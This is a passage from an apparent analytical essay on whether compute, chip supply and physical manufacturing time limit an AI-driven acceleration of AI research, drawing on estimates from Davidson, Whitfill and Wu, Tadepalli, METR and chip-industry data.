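A sceptic can answer that small experiments teach little and that progress depends on trials close in size to the largest models. Davidson points out that such trials have become scarcer over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet algorithms kept improving. This counts against the idea that the trials are essential, but they may still be important, since companies were hiring quickly during the same years and the extra staff may have made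 up for some of the loss.

The formula measures everything against today's mix of people and chips, and with equal weight on each, it gives the same ceiling whatever that mix is. A company with today's chips and a single slow programmer would also have a ceiling of 5.7, even though it would gain far more than that from adding a few thousand people. If today's labs are short of good researchers, 5.7 is too low for them as well.

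Davidson estimates a 10 to 40% chance of a software take-off, defined as effective compute growing at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

### Estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour can substitute for compute in AI research itself. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from various years between 2014 and 2024 to see how each company's mix of chips and staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. They report the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1 / (1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, there is no ceiling on how much extra labour can speed up research without extra compute, and if σ is 0, extra labour is useless without extra compute.

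The first model counts raw computing power and gives a σ of 2.58. Computing became much cheaper, and the companies shifted their spending towards it, as buyers would if they could easily replace one input with the other. The second model counts experiments near the size of the largest AI models and gives a σ of −0.10. Those AI models kept growing, so each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, but the companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

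Almost the same data therefore support either no ceiling or, taken literally, no speed-up at all. The data contain only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This is a particular problem for the second model, because it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

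The second model also excludes Davidson's point that efficient software reduces the compute that experiments need, because it assumes that the largest AI models grow to use up the savings. A company could instead stop enlarging its models for a while and run more experiments, though it might fear that a competitor would not do the same.

Accounting for compute can lower the estimates of r even if compute doesn't impose a hard ceiling. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) reports that giving compute two-thirds of the weight in research cuts the return on labour about threefold, to below 1. The paper proposes giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they achieve, which would provide much better evidence than any of these studies has.

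In most models of the software loop, enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a strong one. That would mean enough first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model drops this assumption and has two conditions for AI progress to speed up without new chips. AI has to take over new kinds of research task quickly enough, or the remaining human work will limit the pace. The computing needed to run AI also has to fall quickly enough, because with a fixed stock of chips, every newly automated task leaves less computing for the others.

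Tadepalli estimates the second return by dividing the growth of software efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, by the growth of research staff, about 2.4-fold, both in logarithms:

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

The 95% range is 0.45 to 2.52. The corresponding figure for taking over tasks is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. This is close to Davidson and colleagues' 50% but does little to confirm it, because the inputs are of much the same kind and Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability. The model also leaves out the computing that experiments need. The rate at which AI becomes cheaper to run accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the result, more than all the other inputs together, so it is what researchers most need to find out.

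### How much of the research AI already does

Since 2026, direct evidence has also come from inside a leading company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways to track how much of the company's research its own AI, Claude, carries out. In September 2026, Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude led about a quarter of the work.

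IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks in each category, and a separate copy of Claude graded the category on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the level below full autonomy, where the AI does most of a task from general instructions and a person supervises.

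Claude's share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it. Claude graded its own work, so the exact figure may be inaccurate, but grading errors are unlikely to explain such a large rise in six months.

The share of work that AI leads is a poor measure of how much faster the research goes. If Claude instantly did the 26% of the work it leads and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with the other tasks could raise this figure, and time spent checking its work could lower it.

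*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week investigation at Anthropic in which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to measure the speed-up. METR estimated that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training did not explain the change, and it saw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year. In METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

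Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets the findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is AI doubling the pace of progress. She writes that if such gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes that each improvement in AI will keep speeding up the next, which is the point in dispute. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the trend leads to an AI that can develop its own successor "given enough compute".

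People close to the evidence also disagree about how much researchers' productivity has to rise to double the pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that it would take roughly ten times the gain it had seen so far. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes that to mean about a 40-fold increase and guesses that a 5-fold increase would be enough. If Anthropic is right, experiments and other bottlenecks already keep most of what AI researchers add from speeding up progress.

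Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR gave AI too much of the credit. A company whose researchers become more productive has a good reason to buy them more chips for experiments, and METR's explanation leaves that purchase out. Tadepalli uses a simple rule for how the two combine:

software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Under this rule, doubling labour alone makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, and doubling the pace with labour alone takes 3.5 times as much labour. Doubling both labour and research compute doubles the pace. Once Tadepalli counts the added compute, AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls below half. Much of what looks like AI speeding itself up would then depend on how quickly the company can get more chips.

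## How fast chips and the stock of computing power improve

The constraint argument's second premise is that the computing power available to an AI grows only as fast as the chip industry improves. People use the name Moore's law for at least four kinds of improvement, and they differ a great deal in speed:

| What grows | Growth per year | Doubling time | Time for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
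| Transistors per unit of area, Nvidia's AI chips, 2017–2026 | 26% | 3 years | 10 years |
| Computation per joule, leading AI chips | 29–40% | 2.1–2.7 years | 7–9 years |
| Computation per dollar, AI chips bought 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years | 6 years |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 150% | 9 months | 2.5 years |

The density figures come from Nvidia's published specifications and the others from Epoch AI. The 150% is possible only because buyers keep spending more.

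### Density, energy and price

Nvidia's V100 chip, from 2017, has 21 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres of silicon. The H100, from 2022, has 80 billion on almost exactly the same area. Blackwell (2024) and Rubin (2026) each join two processors of about that size, with roughly 104 billion transistors per processor in Blackwell and 168 billion in Rubin. Density therefore rose eightfold in nine years, whereas Moore's two-year doubling would have raised it by a factor of 22.

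Chip throughput has grown faster than chip density, increasing about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI found in an earlier analysis that raw operations per second rose only about 20% a year, and that further gains came from shorter number formats and specialised circuits such as tensor cores. A tensor core multiplies blocks of numbers with a single instruction, so less of the chip's area and energy goes to handling instructions.

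AI developers have already gone from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit or 4-bit ones, so number formats can't shrink much further. Going from 32 bits to 4 raises a chip's throughput about eightfold, or 23% a year if spread over a decade. Without that gain, throughput would have grown about 1.3-fold a year instead of 1.6-fold.

Epoch AI gives two slightly different rates for improvement in chips' energy efficiency. One is 40% a year, which would double efficiency in 2.1 years, and the other is a doubling every 2.7 years, or 29% a year. It also reports that the B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, or 32% more each year, which is closer to the slower rate. Chips still use far more energy per operation than the Landauer limit, so that limit won't stop the trend soon.

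Whole systems can improve much faster on particular tasks. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports that a Vera Rubin system, running recorded sessions of coding agents, did up to 30 times as much work per megawatt as a GB300 system. The transistors are only 1.6 times as dense, so most of the gain must come from the rest of the design and the software. The 30-fold figure is the manufacturer's best case, and the average gain may be much smaller.

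Epoch AI found that the computing power of AI chips per dollar grew 49% a year between early 2023 and late 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36 to 66%. It divided the computing power of all the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, after inflation. It measured computing power in bit-operations, meaning operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as more powerful.

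The growth was very uneven. Price-performance improved only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. The 49% figure is unreliable for predicting the next ten years because it comes from twelve quarters of data that include only one big change of chip generation. Since the early 2010s, the amount of computing a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.5 years, which is 32% a year.

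Chip prices also include profit. Google's TPU v6e gives about 2.6 times as much computing power per dollar as the average AI chip sold in late 2025, partly because Google designs the chip itself and pays only its manufacturing partners' costs and margins. If Nvidia halved its prices, its customers would get twice as much computing power per dollar without any engineering progress.

### More chips or better chips

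*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies were rushing to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI finds that this slowdown is not statistically significant and might be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its next-generation Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

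The total stock of computing power has grown at a similar pace. Epoch AI earlier estimated that it had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Li put growth over the latest year at 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing capacity and 4.6-fold for the capacity to run AI agents.

Two factors account for the growth in what buyers get:

computing power bought = spending × computing power per dollar

Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about $39 billion of spending on AI chips in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, all in 2025 dollars. Spending grew 3.1-fold from 2023 to 2024 and 1.6-fold from 2024 to 2025. Chips bought in 2024 gave 23% more computing power per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more than those bought in 2024.

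Other data allow a similar split. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the number of chips shipped by Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, rose 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the computing power shipped doubled.

| | Growth from more hardware | Growth from better hardware | Total | Share from more |
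|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI chips bought, 2023 to 2024 | 3.1 (spending) | 1.23 (per dollar) | 3.8 | 85% |
| All AI chips bought, 2024 to 2025 | 1.6 (spending) | 1.91 (per dollar) | 3.1 | 43% |
| OpenAI, per year, 2024 and 2025 | 3 (power) | 1.3 (per watt) | 4 | 79% |
| Broadcom's TPUs, one quarter of 2026 | 1.65 (chips) | 1.2 (per chip) | 2 | 72% |

(The factors multiply, so the last column compares their logarithms.)

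Between 2023 and 2025, yearly purchases of computing power grew about twelvefold. Higher spending accounts for roughly two-thirds of that growth on a logarithmic scale. If buyers had spent the same amount every year, their purchases would have grown only 2.4-fold. Premise 2 is therefore false for recent years, unless "improves" also covers making and selling more chips.

One company's computing power can also grow faster than the industry's if the company takes a larger share of the supply. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

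These trends would add little computing power during a take-off that lasts days or weeks, because growth of 2.5-fold a year is only about 8% a month.

### What limits the number of chips

An AI chip needs a processor made with one of the most advanced manufacturing processes, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging to join them. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, puts the processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between them.

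Epoch AI identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in chip supply in late 2024 and early 2025. By late 2025 the main bottleneck was probably memory, which only three companies make in quantity. An executive at one of them, Micron, called the memory shortage the worst mismatch between supply and demand in 25 years.

Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor manufacturing. Manufacturers could therefore make many more AI processors by making fewer processors for phones and laptops, but they would have to build new production lines for the memory and packaging. The processor manufacturing capacity that could be diverted from other products may also be shrinking. *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues* (Morgan, 2026) reports that AI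 chips now bring in about a third of TSMC's revenue.

Memory also accounts for most of the spending on AI chip components. Its share rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while the processor's share stayed at 13 to 14%, according to Epoch AI. If transistors cost half as much, the parts for an AI chip would cost only about 7% less.

TSMC is still planning for rapid growth. In January 2026 it forecast that its AI business would grow by a percentage in the mid-to-high fifties each year through 2030. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July that the figure was rising but gave no new number. If spending on AI chips grows 57% a year and price-performance 49%, then

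1.57 × 1.49 = 2.3

so purchases of computing power would grow 2.3-fold a year, not much below the present rate. Wei was frank about how uncertain such forecasts are. Every customer gives TSMC an honest estimate of its own needs, he joked, but "all the truths together is not a truth".

The company is investing another $100 billion in Arizona to build four more fabs, which brings its total investment there to $265 billion. But Epoch AI finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, so an AI looking for more chips would have to outbid existing users.

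Electricity supply limits how many chips can run. Chip performance per watt and per dollar have improved at about the same pace, so each dollar spent on chips still adds roughly the same demand for electricity. Spending grew 1.6-fold in 2025. If it kept growing at that rate for ten years, it would rise 110-fold to about $22 trillion a year, nearly a fifth of the world's present economic output. AI data centres had a capacity of tens of gigawatts in late 2025. A 110-fold rise from 30 gigawatts would bring that to 3,300 gigawatts, nearly as much as the world's power stations now generate on average. Spending growth will have to slow well before then unless AI makes the economy much larger.

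Capital may run short sooner. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Companies can spend more than they earn for a while, but only if lenders and shareholders cover the difference.

Suppose spending on chips stops growing but price-performance still improves 49% a year. The stock of computing power would still grow, because chips from earlier years keep running. If it had been growing 2.5-fold a year, it would grow about 1.9-fold in the first year after spending levelled off, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third, before settling near 1.5-fold a year. From then on, a thousandfold gain would take about 17 years, or 25 at the slower price-performance trend since the early 2010s. Premise 2 would then be close to true, and the constraint argument's estimate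 of 20 years would be about right.

If power stopped growing instead, owners of full data centres would have to unplug old chips to free up power for new ones. Their computing power could then grow only as fast as chips became more efficient, at roughly 29 to 40% a year.

### How much denser chips can get

TSMC's newest process is called 2-nanometre, but the name is only a label, since the finest repeating patterns on such a chip are still roughly 20 nanometres apart. According to Morgan, the process first brought in revenue in the second quarter of 2026, about $1.2 billion, much of it from processors for AMD.

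Each new process now adds less density than earlier ones did. When TSMC went from 7 to 5 nanometres in 2020, it advertised 1.8 times as many logic transistors in the same area. It put the density gain from 3 to 2 nanometres at about 15%. In April 2025 it announced A14, a process due in 2028 with a little over 20% more logic density than the 2-nanometre process. A gain of 20% in three years is about 6% a year, and at that rate density takes more than eleven years to double.

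Most of this slowdown has not yet affected Nvidia's chips, because Nvidia usually adopts a process some years after its introduction. Rubin's large gain over Blackwell came with a move to a 3-nanometre process, and the smaller gains will come with later processes.

On-chip memory has improved less. The standard memory cell in TSMC's main 3-nanometre process is the same size as in its 5-nanometre process. The problem appeared even earlier for Cerebras, when it moved its wafer-sized processor from 7 to 5 nanometres. The transistor count rose by more than half, from 2.6 to 4 trillion, but the memory on the wafer rose only from 40 to 44 gigabytes. This is a particular problem for fast thinking, because the fastest systems for running language models keep the model in on-chip memory.

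Rising costs may end the trend before physical limits do. Moore's original observation was about the number of components per chip at which each component costs least. If a 2-nanometre wafer costs over 15% more than a 3-nanometre one, each of its smaller transistors costs more. Morgan assumes that the newer chips cost more, and adds that they are riskier to make.

Manufacturers can put more transistors in a package without shrinking the transistors. Blackwell already joins two processors, and in March 2025 Nvidia announced plans to join four in a chip called Rubin Ultra, due in 2027. But a package with twice the silicon needs about twice the power and costs about twice as much to make, so joining processors by itself barely improves computation per joule or per dollar. Engineers are also working on stacking transistors, which would allow greater density, though heat is harder to remove from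 a stack than from a single layer.

### The growing cost of each doubling

Moore's law has never been a free gift of physics. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), measured how much research it took to keep the trend going. They defined

research productivity = growth rate of transistor density / number of researchers

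and took the growth rate as constant, at one doubling every two years. To estimate the number of researchers, they added up research spending by Intel, other chip makers and the companies that supply their equipment, then divided the total by the wage of a highly skilled worker. This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since the growth rate stayed the same, research productivity fell 18-fold, or about 7% a year.

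Over those 43 years, the percentage gain per researcher fell, but the number of transistors added per researcher rose enormously. Each doubling adds as many transistors as the chip already had, and the number on a chip rose about 3 million-fold. The finding is sometimes misread as showing that researchers achieved less and less.

For AI researchers, a more useful comparison is between doublings of research and doublings of density. The research workforce doubled about 4.2 times between 1971 and 2014, and density doubled 21.5 times:

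21.5 / 4.2 = 5.1

This is roughly r from the software feedback loop, and Davidson and colleagues use an estimate of 1.2 for AI software. By this measure, chip research has had far higher returns than AI software research, even though each doubling of density took more people than the last. If AI could supply 18 times as many chip researchers and the old pattern held, that would be enough for another 43 years of Moore's law.

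There are good reasons to doubt that the pattern will hold. Bloom and colleagues used data that end in 2014 and assumed a steady doubling that manufacturers were already struggling to achieve. If density now grows 6% a year, research productivity has fallen by another factor of nearly six, even if the number of researchers hasn't grown since. The calculation also treats spending on test wafers and laboratory equipment as wages when it converts research spending into a number of researchers. A million copies of an AI could do a lot of thinking about chips, but somebody would still have to build the machines and run the experiments.

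## What happens when chip designers run on the chips they design

The constraint argument's third premise is that the chip industry keeps its human pace even when AI does the research. A simple counterargument is that an AI engineer who designs a faster chip can move onto that chip and design the next one sooner. Taken literally, this argument leads to infinite computing speed within a few years. Nobody who developed this argument believed that conclusion, but it is still useful to examine which assumptions fail and how much acceleration remains without them.

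### The speed explosion

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff gave an early version of this argument in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). At the time, the work of a few thousand people was halving the cost of computing about every four years. Suppose buyers add machines that can do the same research. Solomonoff reasoned that once the machines match the human researchers in total ability, the halving time should drop to two years.

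In his equations, c is the size of the research community, counting people and machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the yearly spending on research machines.

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

In the first equation, the community grows faster as machines get cheaper. In the second, computing power per dollar grows at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. With A at 0.173, the human community alone doubles computing power per dollar every four years. Each quantity speeds up the other's growth, and c becomes infinite at a finite date.

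If buyers spend enough each year to match the whole human community at the starting price, that date is about four and a half years away. With a tenth of that spending, it is 11 years away, and with a hundredth, about 21.5.

Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations fail before reaching it, though he still thought the research community would very likely grow a hundredfold within the 11 years. The second equation also fits history badly. By Solomonoff's reasoning, the 18-fold rise in chip researchers that Bloom and colleagues measured should have made progress 18 times as fast, but the rate stayed about the same.

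In Yudkowsky's 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity", the researchers themselves get faster, whereas Solomonoff's community only gets larger. Chalmers (2010) quotes the essay's premise in *The Singularity*: "Computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work." Subjective time is time as the researchers experience it, so researchers who think twice as fast get through two subjective years in one calendar year. Each doubling therefore takes half as much calendar time as the one before, and together the doublings add up to four years. Yudkowsky wrote the essay as a teenager and later marked it obsolete.

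Chalmers, a philosopher, called this a speed explosion. He distinguished it from an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one, and pointed out that either could happen without the other. He combined them in an example where each generation is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent than the last. The first ten generations would take a day or two less than four years and end with a machine 1,024 times as fast as the first but only 2.6 times as intelligent.

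Chalmers accepted that physics rules out infinite speed, but he doubted that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits. If he is right, there is a lot of room for growth.

### The derivation

In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky turned the argument into a differential equation. He imagined that the researchers, and everyone else in the economy, were uploads, meaning human minds running as software. The steps are:

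1. Human researchers work at a constant speed, and the speed of computers, s, grows exponentially with calendar time t. In suitable units, s = e^t.
2. Assume that progress depends on how long the researchers have worked and not on the calendar. After y subjective years of work, s = e^y. For human researchers y and t are the same, so the history of Moore's law fits both formulas equally well.
3. Now run the researchers on their own computers. They get through s subjective years in each calendar year, so dy/dt = e^y.
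4. Rearranging gives e^(−y) dy = dt. Integrating both sides gives e^(−y) = C − t, where C is a constant, and therefore y = −ln(C − t).

As t approaches C, the logarithm goes to minus infinity and y goes to plus infinity, so the researchers do an unlimited amount of work before a fixed date.

The same result in months, with computers that double in speed every 18 subjective months, is

18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36

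The equation gives an earlier date of about 26 months because in it the researchers' computers get faster continuously, rather than only after each full doubling as in the series.

Yudkowsky said the scenario was not the tiniest bit realistic. It requires robots and instruments that speed up along with the researchers, and chips that never reach a physical limit. It also requires that extra computing power make the researchers faster. The eightfold gain in throughput from the V100 to the H100 raised a large language model's top speed by only 45%, or about 13% for each doubling. If each doubling of throughput takes two subjective years and raises speed by only 13%, the series of doublings takes about 17 years in total instead of four.

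An owner could use the rest of the throughput to run more researchers, as in Solomonoff's version, but this works only to the extent that many researchers can share the job.

### Using computers and running on them

Chip engineers have used computers for decades, but Yudkowsky thought that faster chips only weakly sped up chip design. He compared the effect to buying a single bond. Someone who earns $100,000 a year and buys a bond that pays $500 a year gets $100,500 a year, and their income stays at that level. To make wealth grow exponentially, the owner has to keep reinvesting the interest.

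To test how much the supply of computers affects the rate of progress, Yudkowsky imagined that Intel's engineers in 2008 had been limited to computers from 1998, or had received sealed computers from 2018. He guessed that the doubling time would have gone from 18 months to 19 in the first case and 17 in the second, because computing power was not holding the engineers back. But if the engineers themselves ran on the chips, chips from six doublings in the future would make them work 2^6 = 64 times as fast.

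Jed Harris, who had worked at Intel, replied in the comments that the company depended on computing far more than this. Engineers looked for the slowest signal paths on a chip by simulating its physics, and better simulations let them cut their safety margins. He estimated that computers from ten years in the future would make design cycles hundreds of times faster. But the number of transistors on a chip depends on the manufacturing process, which takes many physical experiments to improve. Better computers would not speed up many of those experiments, so to be conservative, he assumed they would not speed up process development at all.

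Yudkowsky replied that he had not known how heavily Intel relied on physics simulations. Harris's account suggests that engineers who use fast computers differ less from engineers who run on them than it might seem. In his account, both also have to wait for the factory to produce test wafers, which thinking faster doesn't speed up.

Harris added that design cycles had stayed about the same length even as computers improved, because the chips that engineers had to simulate had become hundreds of times more complex. Simulation time may therefore also limit the speed of progress. If each year of progress needs a month of simulation on the best computers available, even infinitely fast engineers could speed up progress at most twelvefold.

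### Whether a loop has to accelerate

In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson doubted that feedback of this kind is unusual. He argued that people often use tools to improve other tools, and that this occasionally makes a set of tools improve very quickly. These bursts usually run out. By his count, no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

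Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In the 1960s Engelbart led a team that built computer tools partly to make itself better at building more of them. By 1968 the team could demonstrate hypertext, email and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small improvements from a large community, however good the first few ideas are.

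Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had not made his team's engineering much faster, so there was little gain to reinvest. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky wrote that Engelbart "wasn't running on his own chips".

In the same discussion, Hanson objected that "recursion" could mean either accelerating growth or a loop in which each improvement encourages the next. He said nobody had shown that faster researchers would produce accelerating growth, and that such loops exist but need not accelerate. He also complained that the model left out things that even the simplest models of economic growth include. Yudkowsky agreed that some loops never take off. He used "recursion" to mean replacing a formula that depends on time with one that depends on the work done so far, and said the result depends on the formula.

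METR (2026) found that some writers use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to its own development, while others reserve it for strong feedback. Under the broader definition, Intel's engineers had recursive self-improvement in 2008.

A formula with weak returns gives a very different result from Yudkowsky's. An essay from CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, gives the example of chess, where computing power and algorithms improved exponentially for more than 30 years but the programs' ratings rose in a nearly straight line. If designing machines is like this, intelligence might grow at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current level. Intelligence after time T would be roughly proportional to T × log T, which grows barely faster than a straight line.

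Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale, however. A lead of 100 rating points means winning 64% of the time, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1. Linear growth in points is therefore exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, and the chess graph doesn't show which scale suits machine design. Computing power per dollar is a more direct measure of what chip designers produce. It has grown exponentially for decades, although it took more and more researchers to keep it growing.

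### Stalls and physical time

The speed explosion assumes that research always produces faster chips. Yudkowsky also considered a stall, in which chips get no faster during ten years of research, until a breakthrough starts progress again. The researchers work at a constant speed during the stall, so its length in calendar time is ten years divided by that speed. Researchers who think a thousand times as fast as people would get through it in less than four days. At ten times human speed it would take a year, and at human speed ten years. A stall therefore causes the longest delay if it comes just when AI reaches human level.

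This assumes that ten years of thought are enough to end the stall. If the researchers also have to grow crystals, etch wafers and wait for test results, some of the delay will not shrink as they think faster.

Take a chip industry that needs 24 months for each doubling of speed, with 12 months of thinking and 12 of physical work. When the researchers move onto each new generation, the thinking time halves but the physical time stays the same:

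time for doubling number n = 12 + 12 / 2^(n−1) months

The doublings take 24, 18, 15, 13.5 and 12.75 months. No doubling can take less than 12 months, however fast the researchers become. Ten doublings, which make a thousandfold gain, take 12 years. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of physical time.

| Physical share of the 24 months | Lower limit on a doubling | Time for a thousandfold gain |
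|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 4 years |
| 10% | 2.4 months | 5.6 years |
| 25% | 6 months | 8 years |
| 50% | 12 months | 12 years |
| 75% | 18 months | 16 years |
| All | 24 months | 20 years |

The top row shows the speed explosion and the bottom row shows premise 3. Even a 10% share prevents growth from becoming infinite at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the general rule that this kind of growth can happen only if the time for one trip around the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero.

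The calculation may be too pessimistic because it assumes only one doubling per round of physical work. Faster researchers could do much more thinking between rounds and plan larger steps. Suppose every round after the first brings a fourfold gain and takes twice as much thought. With 12 physical months in each round, speed would rise 2,000-fold in a little over eight years, compared with 13 years at one doubling per round. The size of the steps depends on how much the researchers can work out without new experimental results, which may not be very much for a new manufacturing process.

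### From a design to a working chip

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, gives an idea of how the time is now divided. OpenAI developed it with Broadcom to run language models. According to *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), the project took about 16 months from hiring the first engineers in mid-2024 to tape-out, when designers send a finished design to be manufactured. OpenAI (2026) says the design itself began nine months before tape-out and believes this is the fastest such cycle ever for an advanced high-performance chip.

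Tape-out must therefore have come in about the autumn of 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI still had only engineering samples, and it planned to start using the chip in its data centres by the end of the year. That makes nine months of design followed by roughly 14 months of manufacturing, testing and preparation:

9 + 14 = 23 months

If AI had finished the design instantly, OpenAI could have deployed the chip after 14 months, about 1.6 times faster. Those 14 months are about 60% of the total. If all of that time were physical work, a thousandfold gain would be nearly 14 years away. But some of it went to software and testing, and AI could speed up part of that work.

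Design is one of several delays, and the others vary widely:

| Step | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Design a chip, up to tape-out | 9 months for Jalapeño |
| Start printing a new design in an existing fab | Weeks |
| Get from tape-out to first use in a data centre | 14 months for Jalapeño, as planned |
| Bring new technology into existing fabs | Months |
| Print as many AI chips as already exist | 12 months |
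| Build a new fab | Years |

The figures other than Jalapeño's come from Davidson and colleagues. They based the 12 months on Nvidia's AI chip revenue, which had been doubling about every year. That is the time needed to match the number of existing chips, so matching their total computing power could take less. If each new chip did four times as much work as an average old one, three months of production would be enough. A developer could also reserve a larger share of the new chips for its own AI researchers.

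Companies avoid waiting by starting to design the next chip before the last one is finished. By August 2026 OpenAI's second chip was deep in development and a third was under way. This overlap lets them release chips more often than every 23 months, but it doesn't shorten the feedback loop, because the AIs designing the second chip can't run on the first until someone has built and installed it.

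The slowest steps are also the ones that make transistors smaller. A new chip design can often go into production without delay, but an improved machine from ASML, the Dutch company whose equipment prints the finest patterns on chips, has to be built and installed first. New materials can take even longer. AI engineers in a hurry would probably start with better designs for existing fabs and turn to new processes as the gains from design ran out.

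### What AI does in chip design

AI already does some of the work of designing chips. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) describes how the company's models explored possible implementations and shortened the cycle of designing, measuring and checking. The models also improved the arithmetic circuits, which let the team fit more computing power on the chip. According to All About Circuits, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the amount of time the models cut from the schedule "was very surprising to us".

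It's hard to say how much time AI saved. OpenAI says its models sped up "parts of" the design, and Tom's Hardware found it unclear how extensively the companies had used them. Shan and colleagues take the nine-month schedule as proof that AI speeds up chip design, but they also credit heavy spending, pragmatic choices and a very good team. To calculate the speed-up, we would need an estimate of how long the same team would have taken without AI.

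The chip shows that a new design can raise the speed of thought as well as throughput. Running the language model DeepSeek R1 for a single user, it generated 700 tokens a second, while Nvidia's GB300 generated 169. Both systems produced one token at a time. OpenAI achieved this largely by moving less data and cutting delays between parts of the system. The fourfold gain is far larger than the 45% gain from the V100 to the H100, but it will be hard to repeat with every generation, because each one leaves less unnecessary data movement to remove.

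Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the Nvidia systems in OpenAI's tests. Shan and colleagues consider Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin a fairer comparison, and it does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the GB200 system.

After the chip existed, AI could improve its performance further without waiting for a fab. A kernel is a small program that carries out one part of a model's arithmetic on a chip. For selected parts of one model, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than those by human experts. OpenAI's engineers also used AI to get three models outside the original plan running well within two months.

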